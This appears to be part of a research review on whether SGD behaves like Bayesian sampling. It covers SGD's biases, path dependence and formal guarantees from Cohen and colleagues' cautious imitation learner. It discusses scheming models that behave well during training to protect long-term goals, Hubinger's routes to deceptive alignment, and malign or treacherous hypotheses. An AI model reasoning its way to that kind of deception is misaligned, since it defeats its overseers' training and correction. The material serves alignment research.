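| Training images | Random sampling | SGD | SGD's lead (points) | Lead in all six cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 | 16.7 to 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 | 6.1 to 14.9 |
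| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 | 6.7 to 11.7 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. SGD's lead fell sharply from 30 to 300 images in all six cases. The evidence from 300 to 600 is mixed, since the lead grew slightly in three of the six. Plain gradient descent, which uses all the images at every step, still led by 5 to 14 points at 600 images. The numbers don't show whether the lead would eventually disappear, and networks with two-valued weights may not behave like ordinary ones.

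Pakman and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that used larger data sets and continuous weights. In many tasks, the most common networks with low training loss generalised as well as or better than those from carefully tuned SGD. In one task, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

A theorem from October 2026 points the same way. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D with bounded weights, drawn evenly from all those that fit n training examples. Suppose a smaller network, of width w and depth d, can explain the data. They prove that the large network's chance of a wrong prediction on a new example is, with high probability, at most about

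w × d × W × D / n

up to constants and logarithms. The small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, much as a short program has many versions on the 20-bit computer. Continuous weights add a complication, because an exact copy has zero volume. The proof has to show that every weight can shift a little without spoiling the predictions.

For a small network of width 10 and depth 2 inside a large one of width 1,000 and depth 5, the product in the bound's numerator is 100,000, while the large network has about 4 million parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ten million examples would bring the bound down to about 1%. With Peleg and Hein's 16 images, the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out, so it doesn't conflict with their results. The bound also gets worse as W grows with n fixed, so it is consistent with the failure that Alexander and colleagues proved.

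Madhow and Wang show that good generalisation doesn't require a clever optimiser when there are enough examples. They don't show that SGD and random sampling find the same functions, and two learners that are both right 99% of the time can still make different mistakes.

### The objection from cold posteriors

If SGD generalises well because it roughly samples from the posterior, a more exact sample should generalise at least as well. Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested this by sampling from the posterior carefully with Monte Carlo methods. Its predictions were systematically worse than those of single networks trained with SGD. They improved a lot when Wenzel and colleagues "cooled" the posterior, which means using

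p_T ∝ (likelihood × prior)^(1/T)

with a temperature T below 1. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. If one parameter setting is twice as probable as another at T = 1, it is 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable at T = 0.1. Cooling counts the same evidence several times over, which Bayes' rule doesn't allow.

Some researchers replied that these results were due to how the experiments were set up. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports near-optimal performance without cooling, and attributes most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that the usual Bayesian models assume far too much noise in the labels. A second opinion on a carefully labelled image would add little information. Cooling the posterior gives the labels more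 weight, so it may bring the posterior closer to what people believe about the data.

Neither reply has ended the discussion. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that researchers have struggled to determine when the effect occurs, and that one study still found it after accounting for data augmentation in the likelihood.

The objection weakens Mingard and colleagues' result less than it may seem to. Their definition of P_B gives a function likelihood 1 if it fits all the data and 0 if it doesn't. Cooling raises the posterior to a power, which leaves a likelihood of 0 or 1 unchanged, so it can only narrow the prior over weights. They report that the exact form of that prior makes little difference to P(f). But Wenzel and colleagues sampled networks of finite width, while Mingard and colleagues used an approximation that is exact only for infinite width, and they acknowledge that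 the finite networks differed more from SGD.

Cooling is also different from Hubinger's suggestion that SGD finds the single most probable model. Cooling favours individual parameter settings with a high density, and it doesn't favour functions for taking up a large volume. Two settings with equal loss and equal prior density stay equally probable at any temperature.

### Volume near a solution

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes how the posterior depends on the shape of the low-loss region around a solution. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within c of the minimum. For small c,

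V(c) ≈ constant × c^λ

The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, measures how fast the region shrinks as the tolerance tightens. A solution with a smaller λ keeps more of its volume.

In the two-parameter network from the start of this report, the one training example requires w₁ + w₂ = 4, so the settings with low loss form a strip along a line. The strip's width is proportional to √c, so λ is 1/2. If we add a second example that requires w₁ = 2, only (2, 2) fits both, and the settings with low loss form an ellipse around it. The ellipse's area is proportional to c, so λ is 1. Making the tolerance c a hundred times smaller removes 90% of the strip and 99% of the ellipse. In general, λ is half the number of parameters when the loss rises in every direction, and smaller when the parameters can change in some directions without raising the loss.

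With n examples, the posterior shrinks the weight of a setting by a factor of e^(−nc) if its average loss is c above the minimum. Only settings within about 1/n of the minimum count for much, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). To compare two regions, one can therefore compute

n × (average loss) + λ × ln n

for each, and the region with the lower total gets more of the posterior. Suppose region A has an average loss of 0.01 and λ = 5, while region B has a loss of 0 and λ = 20. A is ahead until n reaches a little over 14,000, and then B takes over. So the theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will switch, sometimes abruptly, from a rough but roomy solution to an accurate but cramped one as data accumulate.

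The theory describes switches that happen as n, the number of examples, grows. Networks sometimes improve in stages during training too, but they do so as SGD takes more steps, even if the data set doesn't grow. We therefore can't simply use the theory to predict when those stages will occur.

Comparisons with SGD partly support the idea that it resembles Bayesian sampling. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) describes an experiment with many identical networks trained on a toy data set of two crescent shapes. SGD tended to end at solutions with low learning coefficients, as the theory predicts for the posterior, but it favoured one cluster of solutions more than the approximate posterior did. The two distributions agreed almost entirely after a correction similar to a change of temperature. The experimenters chose the size of that correction by checking how well the distributions matched, so the agreement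 is weaker evidence than a successful prediction made in advance would be.

Scherlis and Belrose tracked Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, through its training. As they expected, the volume of the region with nearly the same behaviour shrank as the model learned more. After a rapid early drop, though, the decline was smooth, with no later jump of the kind the comparison of regions A and B might suggest. Their measure may be poor at detecting such jumps. The exponent they found was half the number of parameters, the value for a region where every change to the parameters changes the behaviour, whereas estimates of the learning coefficient are normally lower. They suspect the difference arises because they measured changes in behaviour instead of training loss, or because they used a bell-curve prior.

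Researchers estimate learning coefficients by sampling around one trained network. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests such samplers on cases where the right answer is known, and finds that they capture information about the local shape of the posterior. But there are no theoretical guarantees that they sample correctly from the whole posterior. Estimating the relative odds of two very different kinds of model would require comparing regions that may be far apart.

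### The chance of drawing a language model

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of Pythia 31M's random starting weights landing near the trained model and behaving like it is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. In the terms of the simplicity arguments, this is a description length of roughly 1.2 billion bits.

Like Huang and colleagues, Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume from distances in random directions. Almost all of the volume comes from a few directions in which the distance is very long, and a random sample nearly always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose say that the simple version of the method is correct on average but usually too low by millions of orders of magnitude. They improved it by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the extra samples, but it is still unclear how close their estimate is to the true volume.

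This matters if we hope to settle the debate about goals by measuring volumes. Carlsmith's estimate of at most 50 extra bits for a non-scheming goal corresponds to at most about 15 orders of magnitude. The volume estimate for Pythia involves 360 million orders of magnitude, and its unknown error could be millions of orders of magnitude, far more than the 15 in Carlsmith's estimate. The method also measures only one region around one network, whereas the total probability of a behaviour is the sum over every region that produces it.

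Pythia 31M is also tiny. In 2021, Roberts and Yaida were already describing networks more than 3,000 times as large. Mingard and colleagues needed up to a million training runs for each comparison, which is feasible for small image classifiers but not for a model that takes months to train once.

### Functions and goals

These experiments also can't distinguish models that behave alike on the test set, and faster computers wouldn't change that. Mingard and colleagues defined a function by its answers on 100 test images similar to the training images. A schemer and an honest model that gave the same answers would count as one function, and P_SGD would give only their combined probability. Separating them would take test inputs on which they behave differently, such as a convincing opportunity to seize power. Larger test sets quickly become impractical, since doubling the number of images roughly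 squares the number of runs needed, for example from a million to a trillion.

Networks that give the same answers can also differ inside. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled for high volume with networks trained by AdamW, a common variant of SGD, on modular arithmetic. Both kinds learned the task and then had to memorise new, noisy data as well. The sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%. Testing their answers before the extra training would not have revealed this difference.

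Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming, though they have only shown that the estimates can pick out a network trained to generalise badly. They also suggest measuring the set of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. That would come very close to measuring P_SGD, and it would work whether or not SGD matches Bayesian sampling.

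## Whether the route taken by training changes what is found

A model can have a high posterior probability even though SGD almost never finds it. The posterior probability doesn't depend on how hard the model is to reach, but SGD has to reach it in small steps down the slope of the loss. If a partly built version of the model doesn't lower the loss, SGD has hardly any slope to follow towards it.

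Training is path dependent to the degree that the final model depends on the order and chance events of training, not just on the data and architecture.

### Learning one variable at a time

The clearest mathematical case concerns functions that ignore most of their inputs. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, consider d inputs, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose d is 100, and compare two targets that use only three of the inputs:

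staircase: x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

product: x₁x₂x₃

Knowing x₁ alone helps predict the staircase, which averages 1 when x₁ is 1 and −1 when x₁ is −1. If x₁ is 1, knowing x₂ helps too, since the average is then 2 when x₂ is 1 and 0 when x₂ is −1. The product, however, averages zero whether we know only x₁ or both x₁ and x₂.

Abbe and colleagues measure this difference with a number they call the leap. Write the target as a sum of products and add the products one at a time, in whichever order keeps the jumps smallest. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any product brings in. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the product a leap of 3, while x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 2. They conjecture that when SGD sees a new example at every step, a target with leap k takes about d^max(k−1, 1) steps to learn. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that gives:

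| Leap | Steps | With 100 inputs | With 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | d | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | d² | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | d³ | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 5 | d⁴ | 100 million | 1 trillion |

The number of examples needed rises so fast because the signal at the start of training is faint. For a product of k variables out of d, the part of the first gradients that points towards the right variables has a size of about d^(−(k−1)/2). With three variables out of 100, that is 1/100, and detecting a signal of that size takes roughly 100², or 10,000, noisy examples.

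A Bayesian who knew that the target was a product of three inputs would have 161,700 candidates. Each example rules out about half of the wrong candidates, so 24 examples would eliminate all the wrong ones about 99% of the time. The right function would then have all of the posterior probability, but SGD would still need thousands more steps to find it.

The route can also help SGD. Kernel methods, including the Gaussian-process predictions that Mingard and colleagues compared with SGD, gain nothing from the staircase's easy first steps. Both targets contain a product of three variables, so kernel methods need at least on the order of d³ examples, or a million, to learn either one. SGD needs on the order of 100 for the staircase. The close match that Mingard and colleagues found on easy image tasks may therefore not hold where one thing has to be learned before another.

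Abbe and colleagues also trained a network of 300 neurons on a target with products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables out of 100. The test error stayed flat for long stretches, then dropped as the network learned each new product. They describe SGD as moving between saddle points, where the loss is nearly flat but can still decrease in some direction. With d input variables, a product of eight takes about d⁷ steps to learn alone, but only about d³ if the target also includes the product of the first four.

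The general formula is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for two-layer networks, normally distributed inputs, a restricted class of targets and a modified form of SGD. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) had earlier given a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for two-layer networks to learn such a target in a number of steps proportional to d.

### Craters and valleys

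The forum user kh thinks the same thing happens in ordinary networks and matters a great deal. In *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, kh pictures rain falling on a landscape with two craters that look identical near the bottom. A long valley runs down into one, while the other is an isolated hole in a plain, so far more of the rain ends up in the first. In a network, the valley corresponds to building one simple useful thing and then another, while the isolated crater requires building both at once. kh expects the overwhelming majority of structures that training finds to have such a path into them, and expects equally complex structures without one to be exponentially harder to reach.

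This is a problem for estimates based on the volume around a finished solution, since the two craters have the same volume near the bottom. kh suggests instead multiplying the chances of taking the right turn at each step. Ten steps with a 90% chance each give an overall chance of about 35%, and ten with a 50% chance each give about 0.1%. Nobody has measured these chances for a large network. kh is about 95% confident in the claims, but only within a way of thinking about "structures" that kh calls "probably silly".

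Different runs usually reach about the same loss, but kh uses the law of large numbers to argue that they could still learn different things. If there are 10,000 useful things a network could learn, and each run learns each of them with probability one half, nearly every run will learn between 4,850 and 5,150. Their losses will therefore be close, but any two runs will share only about half of what each has learned.

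Simon-Pepin Lehalleur, who approaches training through singular learning theory, read kh as claiming that the path training takes greatly affects a network's weights but has very little effect on the function it computes. He thought this view was broadly compatible with his own, in which the shape of the loss landscape controls which structures develop. But if two training runs really produce models that have learned different things, as in the example of the 10,000, those models should answer particular questions differently, even when their average scores agree.

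### Hubinger's two cases

In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger considers both low and high path dependence. If path dependence is low, similar training runs end at essentially the same model, and one can try to predict that model from general biases toward short or fast programs. His comparison of goals by description length applies to this case. If path dependence is high, similar runs can end at very different models. One then has to ask how many changes it takes to reach each kind of model, and how much each change improves the score.

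For high path dependence, Hubinger imagines a network trained on a complex task in environments varied enough to expose any mistake about what its trainers want. Early in training it picks up proxies, which are rough goals that usually correlate with reward, such as moving right in a game where the coin is always on the right. It also learns about the world, and eventually that it is in training. He describes three ways it could then reach a perfect score.

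Training could perfect the model's proxies before the model learns about its situation, in which case the model would gain nothing from deception. Hubinger thinks this order is very unlikely for a complex goal, because each refinement of a decent proxy improves performance less than the one before, and most of the early improvement comes from understanding the world.

Training could also replace the proxies with a pointer to what the model knows about its trainers' wishes. Hubinger considers this more likely but still slow, because there are many ways to get the pointer slightly wrong. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but if people hatched it, it will follow them. Learning that they aren't its mother wouldn't change this, because its rule is to follow the first thing it saw.

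Training could also turn the proxies into long-term goals. A model that understands training and has the goal of collecting coins indefinitely can infer that it should behave well now and collect coins later. Any information it has about what its trainers want then improves its score immediately. Its performance no longer depends on its goal, so training mostly stops changing that goal. Hubinger considers this the shortest of the three routes.

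Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence when he gave the talk, but he expected deception by default under both high and low path dependence. The route through long-term goals has a weak point, because extending the goal's time horizon has to raise the score straight away. Hubinger assumes that the model can already reason from "coins for ever" to "behave well today". A model that doesn't reliably do this reasoning might give up coins now to get more later, and SGD would push the goal back towards the short term. As with the product of three variables, SGD gets little gradient towards a change that helps only in combination with others.

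*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* explains that high path dependence would make it more useful to inspect a model halfway through training, because whatever the inspectors found would probably last. Small early corrections could also have lasting effects. With low path dependence, a late reorganisation of the model could wipe out a good property that had looked stable. But engineers might then be able to choose a prior that disfavours schemers and have training follow it closely, which would be nearly impossible if the outcome depended entirely on the route.

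### Early goals and nearby goals

Carlsmith's counting arguments compare finished models. He also discusses two arguments that follow the model through training.

In one argument for scheming, a model acquires a long-term goal as a by-product of learning its task, before it understands its training. A model rewarded for coins might come to want coins in general, no matter when it gets them. Once it learns how training works, it behaves well to protect that goal. The number of other goals that could lead to scheming doesn't affect how likely this is. The argument depends on whether such goals tend to arise early and whether they survive until the model can protect them. They might well survive if the model has no chance to trade reward now for coins later, because the goal then doesn't affect its score.

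The other argument starts with a model that already understands its training but whose goal doesn't yet earn full reward. SGD changes the goal in small steps, so it may stop at the nearest goal that earns full reward, and that could be a schemer's. The result depends on distance from the current goal. SGD could reach a single schemer's goal close by before a million honest ones further away, and the reverse is equally possible.

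However, Carlsmith notes that this argument draws on how common schemers' goals are in the space of goals, since the more common they are, the more likely one is to be nearby. If 1,000 schemers' goals and one honest goal are scattered at random around the current one, the nearest will be a schemer's 99.9% of the time. But if the space has 100 dimensions, the nearest schemer's goal will typically be only about 7% closer than the honest one. Training has already been pushing the model towards the rewarded behaviour, and if this has moved it even slightly closer to the honest goal, that could be enough to make the honest goal the nearest.

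### Runs that differ only in the random seed

The simplest test of path dependence is to repeat a training run, changing only the random seed. The seed is a number that determines the random parts of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

In the best-known early study, from 2020, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of BERT, an early Google language model, on the same data. According to Hubinger's talk, some copies generalised in almost exactly the same way, but others performed completely differently on further tasks. He adds that reinforcement learning is especially variable, and that the same set-up can learn a task in one run and fail in the next.

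Hubinger's main example of the route not mattering, apart from the work of Mingard and colleagues, is grokking. In grokking, a network trained on arithmetic does badly on new problems for a very long time, then settles on an exact algorithm, whatever happened before. A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* adds that language models of many sizes suddenly form the same copying mechanism at around the same point in training. But kh says that grokking basically happens only when training penalises large weights, so it may be weak evidence about training without that penalty.

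*Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference talk, compares networks that grokked with networks that improved steadily, on modular addition, handwritten digits and a problem from physics. In these comparisons, the route affected how the networks encoded features more than which features they learned.

Agreement between seeds doesn't rule out every kind of path dependence. Another commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* trained a small network on toy data with a penalty on large weights for about 100 steps, then removed the penalty. The network's boundary between the classes differed from that of a network trained without the penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 more steps. He pointed out that even if all but one in 10^15 random starts led to the same result, a simple intervention like this could still produce the exception. His opponent accepted this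 but wouldn't call it path dependence, arguing that the route hardly matters if nobody intervenes.

The public evidence on the largest models is thin and partly anecdotal. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee wrote on X that reinforcement learning on the same data with a new seed gives a model a slightly different personality, and that the company finds personalities very hard to reproduce. But some results suggest that larger models behave more alike than smaller ones do. This evidence moved one writer towards expecting similar models, though they still thought it unclear whether the trend rules out important differences.

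Hubinger expects the similarities to extend to goals. In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, he argues that if AI systems are built alike, whether the first advanced one is aligned will be highly correlated with whether later ones are. In the discussion, he added that he didn't expect unintended goals to differ much between training runs, because they come more from the inductive biases of training than from chance. Copies of one model will share its goals, but models from separate runs may not. That depends on whether goals behave more like overall accuracy, which seeds barely affect, or more like personality. The seed experiments above don't measure goals, so we can't tell from them which is right.

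Reinforcement learning may also add path dependence that experiments on fixed data would miss, because the model's own behaviour helps determine what it trains on. Suppose an agent that has only ever been rewarded for raspberries enters a maze containing a blueberry that gives a reward 100 times as large. If it never goes near the blueberry, it never trains on the larger reward and keeps preferring raspberries. A critic of this example replied that an agent clever enough to avoid the blueberry on purpose would also foresee the reward and go for it. The reply holds only if the agent plans for predicted reward rather than for the things it has already learned to value.

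### How the route changes the odds

For two kinds of model, A and B, one can write

P_SGD(A) / P_SGD(B) = [P_B(A) / P_B(B)] × [r(A) / r(B)]

where r is the factor by which SGD finds a model more or less often than Bayesian sampling would. Arguments about simplicity, speed or volume bear on the first bracket. They predict what training will find only if the second bracket is close to 1, or at least much closer to 1 than the first.

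Suppose a schemer's simpler goal gives it odds of 2^50 to 1 in its favor in the first bracket. If the route to the schemer has 60 more steps than the route to an honest model, and each extra step has a 50% chance of going wrong, the odds become 2^10 to 1 against it. Accounting for the route can just as easily make a schemer more likely. Belrose and Pope's reasons for thinking scheming unlikely, such as the chains of reasoning it needs, are also about the finished model. A schemer that is unlikely by that standard could still be common if most training runs acquire a long-term proxy goal early on and never lose it.

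Some facts about finished models still help predict which one training will find. If one model has a lower loss than another, that is a good reason to expect SGD to move towards it, unless something blocks the way. Carlsmith's point that enough training could make the route irrelevant also holds in the leap examples, where SGD should eventually learn even the bare product. But this would take about a trillion steps with 1,000 inputs and a leap of 5.

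## Whether guarantees for Bayesian learners apply to trained networks

An ideal Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and reweights them all as data come in. It doesn't have to search for them, so it can't miss one that is hard to find. This makes it possible to prove the kind of claim Demski asks for in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, that a bad outcome "has an extremely low probability of happening".

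In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) proved a guarantee for a Bayesian learner that imitates a person, the demonstrator. The learner acts in a world that never resets, so a mistake can be permanent. One of its hypotheses about the demonstrator might be a mesa-optimiser that predicts well for a long time and then makes a harmful prediction.

### A learner that asks when its models disagree

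Each model on the learner's list gives probabilities for the demonstrator's next action, based on everything that has happened so far. Each also has a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that action. It then chooses its own next action as follows:

1. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
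2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the learner has kept two models of the demonstrator, and they give two possible actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and 60% and 40%. The learner takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it takes the first 60% of the time and the second 30%, and it asks the other 10% of the time. Keeping a harmful model can make the learner ask more often, but it can't make any action more likely. As long as the learner keeps the true model, it is never more likely to take a given action on its own than the demonstrator is.

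The constant α therefore has to be small enough to keep the true model. A commenter on the post that presented the result, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, imagined ten billion models with equal weights that have all behaved alike so far. If α is 1/10,000, the learner keeps only 10,000 of them, almost certainly not including the true one. If α is 10^−11, it keeps them all. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of ever dropping the true model is at most α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. For α = 10^−11, this bound is 10%.

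They also limit how often the learner asks. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and k is the number of possible actions, then

expected total of θ³ over all steps ≤ k × α^−3 × (24/w + 12)

The total covers an unlimited number of steps, so it can stay finite only if asking becomes increasingly rare. The main result follows from this. If the demonstrator would be extremely unlikely to cause some event, the chance that the learner causes it while the true model stays on the kept list has an upper limit. This limit falls towards zero as the demonstrator's chance does. The result also requires that an action have the same effects whoever chose it.

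The method worked much better in a small test than these formulas guarantee. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, and gave the learner about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, which would include about 12,000 requests for a restaurant, the learner asked the agent an average of 487 times, and no client quit. If the models start with equal weights, the formula's limit for this example is about 2 × 10^50.

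The limit on the probability of harmful events is even looser. With two possible actions, a prior of one in a million for the true model, and α a thousand times smaller than that prior, the limit for even a single step is below 100% only for events that the demonstrator would cause less than once in 10^100,000,000,000 tries. Cohen was 75% confident that this limit was weak because of his proof technique, not the algorithm.

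All these results assume realizability, meaning that the true model is on the list with a prior above zero. The list can be very broad. For example, it could contain every program whose running time grows no faster than the length of its input, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. Even so, Cohen and colleagues say that any computational model of a demonstrator will differ somewhat from the real person. They think a close approximation might be enough but don't prove it.

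### One true hypothesis among N

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case in which the learner has to ask very often. There are N hypotheses, only one of them true, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. With N = 4, it looks like this, where "a" is what the demonstrator would do:

| Decision | True hypothesis | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C |
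|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | a | a |
| 2 | a | a | b | a |
| 3 | a | b | b | b |
| 4 | a | a | a | b |

A learner that followed the majority would be right on decisions 1 and 2, then cause a catastrophe on decision 3, where only the true hypothesis disagrees with the others. The learner can't know in advance which decision is dangerous, so it must ask whenever the hypotheses disagree. In this example, three questions eliminate all the false hypotheses. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, it could take about a million questions. The number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano expected w to be astronomically small for a detailed model of a person.

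Cohen accepted the arithmetic but found the case preposterous as a picture of real data. He expected that if the first observation were a paragraph of ordinary text, at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the true one would have predicted something else. If each observation removes half of those remaining, about 20 observations eliminate a million hypotheses. This phase ends when the remaining false hypotheses are all good at predicting the demonstrator. From then on, the important quantity is the weight of the malign hypotheses, those that would eventually make a harmful prediction, relative to the weight of the true one.

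Christiano accepted that the early phase would probably go quickly, but he wanted a theorem to cover it because the practical case for the method would depend on it.

### Kosoy's bound on the number of questions

The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy sketched a learner whose number of questions depends explicitly on this ratio. There are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and each hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. The true hypothesis has a prior of at least δ, and the malign hypotheses have a total prior of at most ε. At the start, the learner discards every hypothesis with a prior below δ.

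Write p₀ for the total prior of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and p₁ for those that predict 1. The learner

- outputs 0 if p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1;
- outputs 1 if p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 0;
- otherwise asks the demonstrator.

If one side leads by more than ε, removing every malign hypothesis wouldn't change which side is ahead. The learner therefore does what it would have done without them. Kosoy assumes that this behaviour is safe and that asking never makes safe behaviour unsafe.

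The learner asks only when the two sides are within ε of each other. While the surviving hypotheses have a total prior much larger than ε, each side has about half of it, so every answer removes about half. It takes roughly log₂(1/ε) questions to bring the total down to around ε. After that, each answer still removes at least one hypothesis. Each has a prior of at least δ, so only about ε/δ of them can be left. The total number of questions is therefore about

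log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε = 2^−10 and δ = 2^−20, this is 10 + 1,024, or roughly 1,000 questions. If δ is 2^−110 instead, the ratio ε/δ is 2^100 and the learner might need 10^30 questions, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion questions a second.

Christiano agreed that Kosoy's sketch settled how many questions a Bayesian learner needs when the demonstrator is deterministic. When the demonstrator chooses partly at random, a malign hypothesis can shift the probabilities slightly instead of predicting a plainly wrong action. In that case, he expected the number of questions to grow with (ε/δ)², which would be about a million in the first example. Cohen was a little more cautious about extending the sketch, because chances of error that shrink towards zero can still add up to infinity.

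### How large the ratio might be

Christiano takes a ratio of 2^100 seriously because the models could be enormous. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, a 100-bit difference is one part in ten billion. He would be surprised if the shortest honest model and the shortest treacherous one were almost exactly the same length, unless models' skills are very separate from their values. Carlsmith assumes something close to that separation in his estimate of at most 50 bits.

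The size of the models makes a gap of 100 bits plausible, but it doesn't show which model has the shorter description. Cohen's best guess was that the honest one does. A treacherous model has to predict what the demonstrator would do and also determine when and how to depart from it. Keeping only the part that predicts the demonstrator should give a shorter, honest model.

Christiano replied that a part of a program can be longer than the program. For example, a very short program can list every string of 1,000 bits, but most of those strings take about 1,000 bits each to describe. Similarly, a treacherous model might contain a short procedure for working out an accurate model of a person, while the accurate model itself is long. One could try to give the honest model the same procedure, but Christiano thought the hard part was showing that this always works. If it did, he said, nobody would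 need Cohen's learner, because the simplest model would already be safe. Cohen said this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case he was wrong.

A large ratio doesn't always mean many questions. Cohen pointed out that a single malign hypothesis with n times the weight of the true one takes only one question to eliminate. Christiano answered that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there should be about 2^100 treacherous models no longer than the honest one, one for each way to fill the spare bits. But copies that differ only in unused bits make the same predictions, so one answer from the demonstrator eliminates them all. The number of questions comes near ε/δ only if the malign hypotheses go wrong on different decisions.

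During the discussion, Kosoy changed her mind about how much more weight a malign hypothesis could have than the true one. In some malign hypotheses, intelligent beings are simulating the learner's world in order to influence it. She first argued that such a hypothesis could have far more weight than the true one only if we really were living in a simulation. She later withdrew this because a hypothesis needs both laws of physics and bridge rules, which specify where in the world the learner's observations come from. The simulation hypothesis could have much shorter bridge rules than the true one, because the beings' reasons for targeting this particular learner would help to pick it out.

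Kosoy proposed giving every hypothesis a large fixed allowance for bridge rules that are easy to compute, so that shortening them brings no advantage. Christiano worried that a prior like this would have other gaps for a malign hypothesis to exploit unless the prior's designers got everything right. She expected most mistakes in a prior to affect ε and δ about equally.

### From many hypotheses to one network

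Hubinger at first objected that Cohen's post assumed the problem away. He thought the Bayesian learner represented the trained network, and nobody can guarantee that a trained network reasons like a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection when another commenter explained that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which selects among models that might be mesa-optimisers.

Hubinger still thought that most of the danger comes from the ways in which gradient descent is not Bayesian. Cohen's guarantee depends on keeping a huge number of hypotheses and tracking each one's performance, so that the learner can always detect when the true model's predictions differ from the others'. Hubinger expected developers to use a local search such as SGD, because it gets more out of the same computation. A local search returns something like the single most probable model, or the easiest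 one to find. If that model is deceptive, he said, it is "cold comfort" that a correct one exists elsewhere in the space.

Kosoy thought this distinction was too sharp. She expects any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian inference, in the sense that it needs few examples to learn whatever some sufficiently rich prior makes probable. One would still have to prove this for a particular algorithm, then modify the algorithm so that it requests help when its confidence is low. Hubinger agreed that SGD must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but he didn't think this would necessarily provide error bounds or a list of the top models. The measurements of SGD as a sampler don't provide such a list either, since they can't show that training will find a rare function.

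Kosoy suggested several substitutes for the list. Developers could train a population of networks from different random starts, or add noise to gradient descent, and treat the results as the leading hypotheses. They could also train a second network to make the opposite prediction and check whether it takes longer to train or needs larger weights. If the opposite prediction is almost as easy to learn, the system should ask a person.

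Hubinger objected to using a population of networks, arguing that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike. Another commenter worried that their errors would be correlated for the same reason, and Cohen agreed that they might be. Cohen claimed to have solved the problem only "in theory (i.e. for idealized Bayesian reasoning)".

Even independent samples from the posterior could miss the honest model. Suppose its posterior probability is 2^−20, about one in a million. Cohen's learner would keep it as long as α was small enough. A population of 1,000 networks drawn from the same posterior would have only about a 0.1% chance of including it, and an even chance would require about 700,000 networks. If training instead returns the most probable model every time, a larger population doesn't help.

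### Training a network to ask

Kosoy also suggested training one network to do the cautious learner's job. The network would practise on a large number of artificial worlds drawn from a simple prior. It would get no reward for asking, and for making a prediction it would get

1 − (1 − c) × the largest value of (p + e)/(q + e) over all outcomes

where p is the probability the network gives an outcome, q is the true probability, and c and e are small constants. If c is 0.1 and e is small enough to ignore, a perfect prediction earns 0.1. A prediction that doubles the probability of any outcome earns −0.8 or less, so the network should answer only when it is confident.

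Hubinger replied that training on this reward doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue it, which is the problem the method was supposed to solve. Kosoy answered that developers could measure how well the network did. Testing it in n artificial worlds would bring its chance of failure in a new one down to about 1/n, so reaching one in a million would take around a million worlds. That is a lot of testing, but the amount needed doesn't grow exponentially.

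Kosoy's calculation treats the real world as another draw from the prior that produced the artificial worlds. This is a stronger form of realizability than Hubinger had in mind. He had taken the word to mean only that the true model has a nonzero prior probability, which doesn't help if a deceptive model has a higher one. Kosoy argued that Hubinger should then regard realizability, rather than the difference between deep learning and Bayesian inference, as the main weakness of Cohen's result. Hubinger agreed that realizability was the difficulty under her definition, but he seriously doubted that the assumption would hold in practice.

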